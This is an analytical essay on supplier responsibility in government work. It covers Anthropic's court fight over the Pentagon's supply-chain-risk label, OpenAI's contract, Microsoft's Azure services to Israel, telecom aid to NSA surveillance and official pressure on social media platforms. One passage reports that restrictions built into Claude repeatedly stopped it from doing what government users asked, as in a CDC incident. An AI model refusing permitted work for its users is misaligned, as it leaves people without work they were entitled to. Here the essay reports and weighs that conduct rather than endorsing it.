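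The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had asked for a say during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence of such a demand beyond the usage policy. Michael later explained that he was referring to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, Anthropic's willingness to consider exceptions made its position worse, because the company would have to decide on them during operations, which a flat ban would not require.

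### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin heard one case, and a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the panel's opinion in detail.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
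|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot reach a model that the department is running | It shapes each new version, and the department needs new versions |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
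| Result | Designation unlawful, as was the wider ban | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the broader definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the panel also pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

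The courts disagreed about motive, though. The D.C. Circuit's explanation fits with Anthropic having campaigned for AI regulation for years without being punished, and with the department acting only after the refusal. Lin's explanation better accounts for how far the department went. A buyer who cannot agree on terms normally goes to another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Instead, the President extended the ban to agencies that had no part in the negotiation. The written justification also came after Hegseth's announcement, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract.

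The department's reasoning changed too. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates, and the government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, leaving trust as the only difference between them.

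Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought Congress had meant deceptive interference, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In later disputes about blame, a supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" clause can now claim with more justification that it could not refuse. Refusing was possible, but Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

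The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The designation that the panel upheld stands in the meantime. The department had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

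### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and published extracts from the contract. The extracts allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it had kept Anthropic's two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions about people.

Both claims can be true because of the wording of OpenAI's limits. The published clause on weapons bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of them requires it, the clause does not prohibit this use. Anthropic's ban applied regardless of law or department policy. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limit later by rewriting its own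 rules.

After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" leaves out the case that had worried Amodei, in which a model gathers more information than its user intended.

OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It said that it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and have security-cleared staff involved. If that works as described, OpenAI can see more of the military's use than Anthropic could with Claude Gov, and is more likely to notice a breach. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day that it took Anthropic's place. If shaping what a model will do counts as a supply chain risk, as the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests, a company that runs its own safety systems on military work would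 seem to pose one too, unless what matters is whether the department has agreed to the arrangement.

Outsiders know these terms mostly because the companies chose to publish parts of them or because someone sued. The Intercept had to sue for records about the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which it reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

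### Venezuela, Iran and who named whom

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to media reports that Anthropic filed in court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael cited this kind of questioning as one reason to distrust Anthropic, writing that it raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Judge Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive who raised the matter was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else.

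Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could find out what its model was doing. Whatever the executive meant, the department then used the question against Anthropic, and other suppliers will have noticed. A supplier that doesn't ask avoids that trouble and can later say truthfully that it did not know.

The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. The statement did not name a supplier. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion piece by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, says that Anthropic's model was used in both Venezuela and Iran.

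The military has said humans are responsible and others have blamed the vendor, but neither account connects a particular model output to a particular target. "Humans make the final call" would be a full answer if the humans had enough time and information to reject what the software suggested. A person who approves a list of targets in seconds makes the final call only formally. Judging whether people could reject the suggestions would require knowing how long they spent on each decision, what the system displayed and how often they overruled it, and the military's general statement includes none of this.

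### Microsoft and the defence of not knowing

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are a better test of the claim that a company cannot know how its technology is used, because Microsoft later found out. In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

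That August, the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

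Microsoft's remark in May was accurate but incomplete, because the archive was on Microsoft's servers rather than the customer's own. The investigators did not need to read the stored calls. Smith said they had left customers' content alone and used the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records, which existed before the newspapers asked, showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought.

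Microsoft has a partial defense. Cloud customers, including hospitals and newspapers, need to trust that their provider will not read their files, and Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained without doing so. A large storage bill is also weak evidence of anything until somebody says what to look for. But Microsoft could have asked why an intelligence agency needed so much space without reading any content. The case suggests that a company that cannot see a customer's data may still be able to find out how the customer uses its service, so it should have to show separately that it could not.

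Anthropic has a stronger claim to ignorance than Microsoft did, because it had no running system to inspect and the department or its contractors held the evidence. But its ignorance was partly the result of a contract it signed. A supplier can ask for audit rights, a duty to report certain uses, or summaries of what its monitoring system finds. If it sells to an intelligence or military customer without any of these, it has chosen not to know and can be asked to justify that choice. Thompson's excuse of ignorance is much weaker for a supplier that has made it.

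### Should the supplier have a say?

The best argument for the government is that its officials can be held to account. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off a programme and a court-martial can try an officer, but the public doesn't elect Anthropic's board. In America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it may not become part of military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit majority similarly wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks.

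Terms like "mass surveillance" are also vague, and a commander cannot plan around a supplier's future reading of them. If the makers of the model, the cloud service and the targeting software each brought their own list of restrictions, the military could do only what all three allowed. A company's principles may also change with its owners or its finances. According to the Just Security piece, Anthropic removed a central commitment from its own safety policy in February 2026, during the dispute, partly because competitors were moving ahead.

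The argument is strong against a supplier that interferes with a system in use, but weaker against one that states its terms beforehand and accepts losing the sale, as Anthropic did. The department could have bought from others, as Hegseth told Amodei, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its vendor. A supplier's refusal to sell for a particular use amounts to a veto only if nobody else can supply the system.

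Some hold suppliers responsible for the harms they can foresee. They argue that a model's maker knows better than a buyer how the model fails, so if it expects the model to misidentify people, it is responsible for choosing to sell it for picking targets, whatever the buyer then does. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should try to prevent harms directly linked to their products through business relationships, even if they did not contribute to those harms. On this view, a supplier can be responsible even when the purchase is lawful, just as an arms maker can be responsible even when it has an export licence. Legality may also be a low standard where the law is old or secret, as Amodei argued about surveillance.

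Almost any military use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in some sense. A company that sells a chatbot to an army can foresee that somebody will use it to help plan an attack, but it would be odd to hold the company responsible for every such attack. The duty has to cover something narrower, such as uses that the supplier has tested and found unreliable, or uses that it has specific reason to suspect. Both of Anthropic's red lines at least partly fit the first description, and Microsoft's archive fit the second by August 2025 at the latest.

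The two arguments concern different decisions, so they conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. An elected government can have the final say on the use of force while a supplier answers for what it sold, to whom and with what warnings. But the government argues that officials should decide because the public can hold them to account, and the public can only do that if it can find out what they decided. A department has taken the authority without much of the accountability meant to justify it if it says every lawful use is its own decision to make, but releases its contracts only when sued and does not say which company's model it used in a war.

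## Phone companies and the US surveillance programmes

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the largest US phone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warrantless access to calls, emails and calling records. Customers sued the companies and then the government. Both defeated the lawsuits, and no ruling on whether the warrantless programme was legal survived an appeal.

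### The letters to the companies

The fullest public account of the companies' role is a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. It refers to the companies by letter. Companies A, B and C could together give the agency access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the United States.

President George W. Bush authorised the programme on 4 October 2001. According to a former NSA official, Companies A and B had already contacted the agency to ask "what can we do to help?" Agency staff approached all three companies the following week and told them that taking part was voluntary. The companies agreed within days. On 16 October the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, sent the first formal letters, telling the companies that the president had authorised their help and the attorney general had agreed it was legal.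 According to the dates in the draft, the companies were already supplying calls by then. The agency had sent 147 of these formal letters by December 2006.

The letters gave the companies less protection than the law offered. US wiretap law shielded a phone company that held a court order or a written certification that no warrant was necessary. The attorney general sent companies A, B and C such a certification on 24 January 2006, more than four years after the programme began, five weeks after the *New York Times* revealed it and one week before AT&T's customers sued. The draft mentions no earlier certification of this kind.

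Some companies worried about this sooner. In 2003 Company C asked for the attorney general's written opinion and an instruction to comply, and received a letter directing it to help. After the *New York Times* story, one provider no longer wanted to hand over calling records on the president's authority alone and asked for a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves intelligence surveillance, issued one in May 2006, and collection continued without a break. The order tightened oversight of the NSA, but the main change for the company was that it could now say it had no choice.

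The companies also had a warning in March 2004. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the law prohibited the programme's bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacted whom), and Bush renewed the programme without the attorney general's signature. Earlier NSA letters to the companies had named the attorney general as the person who approved the programme's legality, but the next letters named the White House counsel.

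### Companies that refused

Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the attorney general and did not take part because of its possible liability. Company G's general counsel wanted to consult outside lawyers, and the NSA dropped the company so that fewer people would learn of the programme. The draft records no penalty for either company.

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a phone company in the western United States. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had obtained a huge number of calling records from AT&T, a story Wolfson discusses in *The NSA, AT&T, and the Secrets of Room 641A*. The newspaper also reported that Qwest had refused because the agency had no court order, and that the agency had hinted Qwest could lose future classified work if it refused.

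Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, alleged that refusing the NSA had done his company much greater harm. In court papers that became public in October 2007, he claimed that the agency had made a request in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, which Qwest thought illegal. When Qwest refused, he claimed, the NSA dropped it from a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nacchio had a strong motive to say this, because a jury had convicted him of insider trading that April for selling shares when he knew Qwest might miss its revenue targets, and the expected government contracts helped to explain his optimism. No court ruled on whether the NSA had retaliated.

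The inspector general's draft complicates Nacchio's story. The NSA asked Company E for calling records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's territory. The chief executive agreed in February 2002, when Nacchio still ran Qwest, but the general counsel later decided against it. If Company E was Qwest, the refusal came from its general counsel rather than from Nacchio. Either way, a large carrier refused and stayed in business, so the companies that took part cannot say that refusing was impossible.

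### Mark Klein and Room 641A

Mark Klein was an AT&T technician in San Francisco. He told the news programme Democracy Now! that someone from the NSA visited his office in late 2002 to interview the only technician who would be allowed to work in a new room at another AT&T building. In 2003 AT&T moved Klein to that building, at 611 Folsom Street, and put him in charge of its internet equipment.

Cables carrying traffic between AT&T's network and the rest of the internet met on the seventh floor. Cindy Cohn, one of the lawyers who later sued AT&T, writes in The MIT Press Reader's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that Klein found the cables also ran down to a cabinet on the sixth floor, next to the secret Room 641A. The cabinet held splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable into two signals carrying the same data. One signal continued to its destination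 and the other went into the room. In a statement reproduced in CorpWatch's *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, Klein pointed out that the circuits did not need the cabinet and worked slightly worse with it. He concluded that its only purpose was to let a third party examine the traffic.

On 20 January 2006 Klein took AT&T's engineering documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. His evidence showed that AT&T copied its customers' traffic and sent it to a room that only people cleared by the NSA could enter. Klein had no such clearance, so his evidence could not show what happened to the traffic there, and this became important in court.

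### *Hepting v. AT&T*

EFF sued AT&T on 31 January 2006 on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers. The government joined the case to stop it, invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. AT&T claimed immunity. Judge Vaughn Walker rejected both claims that July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal in 2007 but had not ruled when Congress changed the law.

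The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 required judges to dismiss a lawsuit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified that at least one of five conditions applied. *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), a Ninth Circuit decision, lists them. The first three covered help given under a secret court's order, a certification under existing law, or a directive under surveillance statutes. The fourth covered help with a counterterrorism programme that the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, if the company had received a written request describing the programme as authorised and lawful. The fifth was that the company had not helped at all. The judge had to accept the certification unless it lacked substantial evidence, and could not reveal which condition applied if the attorney general declared that publication would harm national security.

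Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a certification in September 2008 covering all the companies in the litigation. He noted publicly that the conditions also covered companies that had provided no assistance. When Walker dismissed the case in June 2009, AT&T's customers therefore could not learn from the court whether AT&T had obeyed an order, agreed to a request or done nothing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012.

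The Ninth Circuit thought this was fair to the customers partly because they could still sue the government. It called government officials and agencies the "primary players" in the alleged wiretapping. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that Congress had "simply limited the universe of responsibility to government defendants".

### *Jewel v. NSA*

EFF had already taken that route in September 2008, when it sued the NSA and other agencies on behalf of AT&T's customers, using much of the same evidence. Walker dismissed the suit in January 2010 because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. This requirement, known as standing, stops people from suing over a general grievance. The Ninth Circuit revived the case on the same day that it upheld AT&T's immunity.

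According to EFF's history of the case, the district court rejected the state secrets argument in July 2013, after Snowden's leaks had led the government to confirm the programmes. In February 2015 it ruled against the customers on the tapping of internet cables, holding that they could not prove how the tapping worked and that state secrets prevented them from finding out. In 2016 the court let EFF formally question the NSA for the first time, but the NSA gave substantive answers only to the judge, in classified form. The court dismissed the remaining claims in April 2019.

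In *Carolyn Jewel v. NSA* (2021), a Ninth Circuit panel that included McKeown upheld the dismissal in four pages. It relied on standing alone and did not decide whether state secrets would also have ended the case. It also held that the district court could refuse the customers' lawyers secure access to the classified evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 13 June 2022 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, 2022).

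Congress had directed AT&T's customers to sue the government instead of the company, and they lost because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their own messages. AT&T and the NSA held the best evidence, but AT&T no longer had to answer the customers' claims and the NSA could keep its evidence secret. Each rule has a reasonable purpose, but together they meant that neither defendant had to justify its actions at trial.

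Other lawsuits show how much depended on proof. An Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, had an unusual advantage because the government had accidentally given it a classified document about its own surveillance. It won before Judge Walker but lost on appeal because Congress had not agreed to let people claim damages from the government under that part of the law. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, et al v. Barack Obama, et al* (2012), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the plaintiffs had faced a "moving and shrinking target". The foundation behind Wikipedia sued over the tapping of internet cables and lost because of the state secrets privilege, according to Mealey's *Wikimedia Denied Certiorari Over State Secrets Privilege In NSA Surveillance Suit* (2023).

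The American Civil Liberties Union did better against a later programme that collected calling records under court orders. Snowden had leaked an order addressed to a Verizon company, and the ACLU could show standing because it was a Verizon customer. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. EFF's description of mass surveillance as "essentially unreviewable" is therefore a little too strong, though the court's review depended on the leak.

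### Was immunity fair to the companies?

The Senate Intelligence Committee argued that the companies could not defend themselves, because the government kept secret whether any particular company had helped. Even a company with a valid court order could not produce it in court. The committee also expected companies that faced years of litigation to refuse lawful requests in future. On this view, the state should be responsible for its own legal mistakes, because a phone company in October 2001 had a senior official's word that the president and the attorney general had approved the programme, and it could not read the classified legal opinions behind their approval.

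This is a good defence of what the companies did in the first weeks. It is weaker for later years, because the companies had lawyers, the law specified which documents they needed, and others had refused because those documents were missing. Congress also did not make good faith a condition of immunity. A company qualified if it had a written request of the right kind, whatever its own lawyers believed. The letters of March 2004, which no longer mentioned the attorney general's approval, would probably have been enough.

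The defence also assumes that somebody can hold the state accountable for its mistake. In 2008 the Senate voted down a proposal by Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse to let the lawsuits continue with the government as the defendant in the companies' place. The change would have protected companies that relied on official assurances while still allowing a court to rule on the surveillance.

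### PRISM and "direct access"

The same 2008 law created Section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad and compel US companies to hand over their communications. In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published leaked NSA slides about PRISM, a programme under Section 702. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. The companies quickly denied this.

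| Company's statement | What it denied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Google had joined no programme that gave the government "direct access to our servers" | Officials searching Google's computers themselves | Google retrieving data and passing it on |
| Apple had "never heard of PRISM" | Knowing the programme's name | Receiving legal demands under Section 702 |
| Microsoft did not take part in any broader "voluntary" national security programme | Helping by choice | Obeying compulsory demands |

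In March 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, held a hearing on Section 702. Its members asked the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, whether the collection had the companies' full knowledge and assistance, and he said yes. He said PRISM was an internal government name and that the companies received compulsory legal process. The Guardian first reported this as contradicting the companies' denials, then amended its article to remove that claim.

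The board's report that July explains how both sides could have been telling the truth. The government sends a provider an identifier such as an email address, and the provider must hand over the messages sent to or from it. Google had said it usually delivered data by secure file transfer or in person. The NSA therefore got the data without searching the servers itself, and a company could know about the demands without knowing the agency's name for the programme.

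The companies had some excuse for this wording. The slide was misleading, the law stopped them from discussing the demands they received, and silence would have looked like an admission. Google's statement also said that it gave governments data in accordance with the law. But most readers wanted to know whether the NSA was getting their emails from these companies, and a denial of "direct access" seemed to answer that. A company could have written only that it obeyed lawful demands, including some it could not discuss.

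These companies had less freedom to refuse than the phone companies had in 2001. Yahoo challenged demands made under a 2007 predecessor of Section 702, but a secret court ruled against it in 2008. Documents released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day. The companies could accurately say that they were compelled to take part in PRISM, but they could not give details until the government allowed it.

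### The secret ruling on Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702 on 17 March 2026. The court had objected to search filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without the legally required approvals, written justifications or records, according to a WIRED report summarised in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026). The public cannot check this account because the government has not released the ruling.

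Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had 180 days to declassify the ruling and missed the deadline of 13 September. Parts of the ruling may reveal how the agencies work, which would justify redacting them. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff also called the delay illegal, and asked the director of national intelligence and the attorney general to name, by 6 November, the officials responsible.

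If WIRED's account is right, the fault lay with the government's analysts and the rules for their searches. A company that received a Section 702 demand had to obey it and had no control over how analysts later searched the data. Its customers could reasonably blame the government, but the government is withholding the document they would need to learn what the government did wrong.

The ruling also matters to Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote in November that the court's order was the only legal document keeping the programme running while lawmakers tried to restore the statute. EPIC had filed an FOI request for the ruling on 7 October. The intelligence director's office agreed to handle it quickly, then stopped replying, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued on 24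 November, and the ruling was still secret four days later.

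## Government pressure on social media platforms

When the NSA wanted help from the phone companies, some of them asked for a letter, and the letters later showed who had asked for what. Officials who want a social media platform to take something down seldom need a letter. They can apply informal pressure, known as jawboning, by email or phone. This leaves especially little trace on social media because platforms have their own rules against threats, false medical claims and much else, so an official can report a post for breaking them. If the platform agrees, it records the removal as enforcement of its own policy, and the person who posted may never learn that an official asked for it.

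### Drill music and the Metropolitan Police

In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap popular among young Black British people. The police feared that the track would provoke gang violence and asked Meta to review every post containing it. According to the Oversight Board (2022), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, Meta's specialists relied on information from the police to find a "veiled threat" in the track's reference to a 2017 shooting. They removed the track from an Instagram account that had promoted it and from 52 other posts, and Meta's automated systems later removed it another 112 times. Formally, Meta was enforcing its own policy on violence and incitement.

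The Board overturned the decision because Meta had too little evidence of a credible threat. It also found that users could not appeal to the Board in such cases, because Meta's internal specialists, whose decisions were closed to appeal, handle nearly all police requests. The police had issued no order that the musician could challenge instead.

The Board used a freedom of information request to ask the police how common such requests were. The police sent figures in October 2022, but told the Board in January 2023 that most of them were wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2023) gives both sets of figures.

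| Requests about drill music, June 2021 to May 2022 | First answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| To all social media and streaming companies | 286 | 992 |
| Resulting removals | 255 | 879 |
| To Meta | 21 | 28 |
| Resulting removals by Meta | 14 | 24 |

The police reported no requests about any other kind of music. On the corrected figures, the companies removed content 89 per cent of the time. The police may have been good at spotting posts that broke the rules, or the companies may have tended to defer to them. In the one case that the Board examined, Meta had deferred to the police.

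The police had no written policy or criteria for deciding what to report. They told the Board that they ask platforms to take a "robust & rapid approach to removing content" that officers flag as harmful. But the Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no*, a later answer to a different requester, states that the force "does not request the removal of content". It says the force only refers breaches of the platforms' guidelines and leaves the decision to the platforms. It also says the force does not record whether music is drill, although the police had told the Board that all 992 requests were about drill.

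The counts are also hard to reconcile. The later answer lists 249 referrals to YouTube between April 2020 and March 2022, but Vice's *YouTube is Working With Met Police*, which also used FOI data, reported 510 in 2021 alone. The police may have counted different things. But even though a public body supplied these records in answer to direct questions, outsiders cannot tell from them even roughly how many videos the police wanted removed.

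### The messages in *Murthy v. Missouri*

The largest body of evidence about jawboning comes from a lawsuit against the Biden administration. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users alleged that officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. They relied on the First Amendment, which stops the government, but not private companies, from suppressing speech, so they had to show that the government was responsible for what the platforms did.

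The record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows several kinds of contact between federal agencies and platforms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent platforms examples of misleading posts, and the platforms often asked it to check claims. The FBI warned them before the 2020 election that Russia might leak hacked material. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation, typically with a note that it would not reward or punish a company for its response.

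The White House was more aggressive. In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, its director of digital strategy, emailed Facebook under the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Andy Slavitt, a COVID-19 adviser, wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Facebook explained that a Tucker Carlson video about a vaccine did not break its rules and that it would show the video to fewer people rather than remove it. Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection".

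Officials also increased the pressure in public. In May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, asked platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and mentioned in the same answer that President Biden supported antitrust enforcement. On 16 July Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Days later the White House communications director said officials were reviewing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Facebook asked officials how to "get back to a good place" with them, and in August it told the Surgeon General's office it would expand its COVID-19 policies.

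In July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana ruled that officials had probably coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms, making the platforms' decisions legally the government's own. He barred a long list of officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed his order but mostly agreed. It defined coercion as hinting that refusal would be punished, and significant encouragement as taking an active, meaningful part in controlling the platform's decision. It found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms, while the CDC and CISA had probably only significantly encouraged them.

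### Why the Supreme Court dismissed the evidence

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three, without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the same defect that had ended *Jewel v. NSA*. They had to show that officials had caused their injuries and that a court could remedy them. Because they wanted an order about future conduct, they also had to show that officials would probably harm them again.

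Barrett required proof that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on that topic. Most of the plaintiffs could not provide it. Some complained about LinkedIn, but there was no evidence that the White House had ever contacted it. Others did not give dates, so the Court could not tell whether Facebook had acted before or after officials contacted it.

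Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against vaccine mandates, came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to government pressure. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it had already stopped recommending health groups, and the suggestion was about recommending groups, not deleting them. Facebook had also begun limiting the reach of Hines's pages in October 2020, before Biden became president. Barrett accepted that one or two of the other links Hines drew might be real, but thought the pressure had faded by the time Hines sued in August 2022.

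Much of the case depended on the platforms' own motives. Facebook had announced tougher COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before Biden's officials began talking to it, and platforms sometimes told the White House that a post it disliked did not break their rules. Barrett acknowledged that officials had "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices", but the plaintiffs could not say which ones. She reasoned that even if pressure had led to a policy, an order against officials would not make a platform abandon it.

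Unclear responsibility for a removal makes it harder for users to sue. A user generally cannot sue a platform under the First Amendment because the platform is private, and cannot sue the officials if the platform might have removed the post anyway. Officials therefore face less legal risk when they press a company that already agrees with them. AT&T's customers lost because the government kept the evidence secret, but the *Murthy* plaintiffs had a record of more than 26,000 pages and lost partly because it showed that either government pressure or the platforms' own policies could have caused the removals.

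The barrier has a reasonable purpose, because courts should not hold officials responsible for what a company chose to do by itself. The Court also had reason to doubt Doughty's findings. He had described a streamlined process at Twitter for handling "censorship requests", but the evidence was about a White House official reporting a fake account in the name of Biden's granddaughter. Barrett also left room for other lawsuits, writing that if the plaintiffs had sought compensation, the question would simply have been whether officials caused their past injuries.

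### The dissent and Zuckerberg's letter

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, thought that Hines had shown enough to sue. He cited a 2019 case in which New York challenged a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The state could not identify which households would refuse to answer because of the question, but the Court accepted that some predictably would. Alito thought it equally predictable that Facebook would yield to the White House. He reasoned that Facebook applies general policies to individual posts, so officials who changed the policies affected users like Hines even if the officials had never heard of them. He also thought the officials' threats remained in force after they stopped repeating them. He warned that officials would conclude that a campaign of coercion "carried out with enough sophistication" may succeed.

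Barrett replied that the census evidence isolated the effect of the citizenship question, because noncitizens had responded less often to earlier surveys that asked about citizenship. Facebook, by contrast, had started restricting Hines before the White House got involved. She also noted that Alito relied on injuries that Hines had not claimed.

The best evidence for Alito's side came from inside Facebook. In February 2021 it began removing posts claiming that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, which it had previously only made less visible. An executive later explained that it had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". This indicates that Facebook would not have made this change without the pressure, though the policy did not concern Hines. Alito also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, expressing regret about what happens "when we compromise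 our standards due to pressure from an administration".

Two months after the ruling, in a letter of 26 August 2024 to Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg wrote that Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" over COVID-19 content. He also accepted responsibility, writing that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down". The two claims are compatible, but the letter did not list which removals Facebook would have made without the pressure, which the plaintiffs had needed to know. It also came three years late, when Facebook would not need that administration's goodwill for much longer. A public statement in 2021 would have let users complain to the right people.

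### How the case ended

The lawsuit went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence about standing. The administration changed before they finished. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order stating that the previous administration had suppressed speech by coercing social media companies. The Justice Department, which had defended the case, now agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the plaintiffs joined the government, Jay Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Martin Kulldorff at its parent department.

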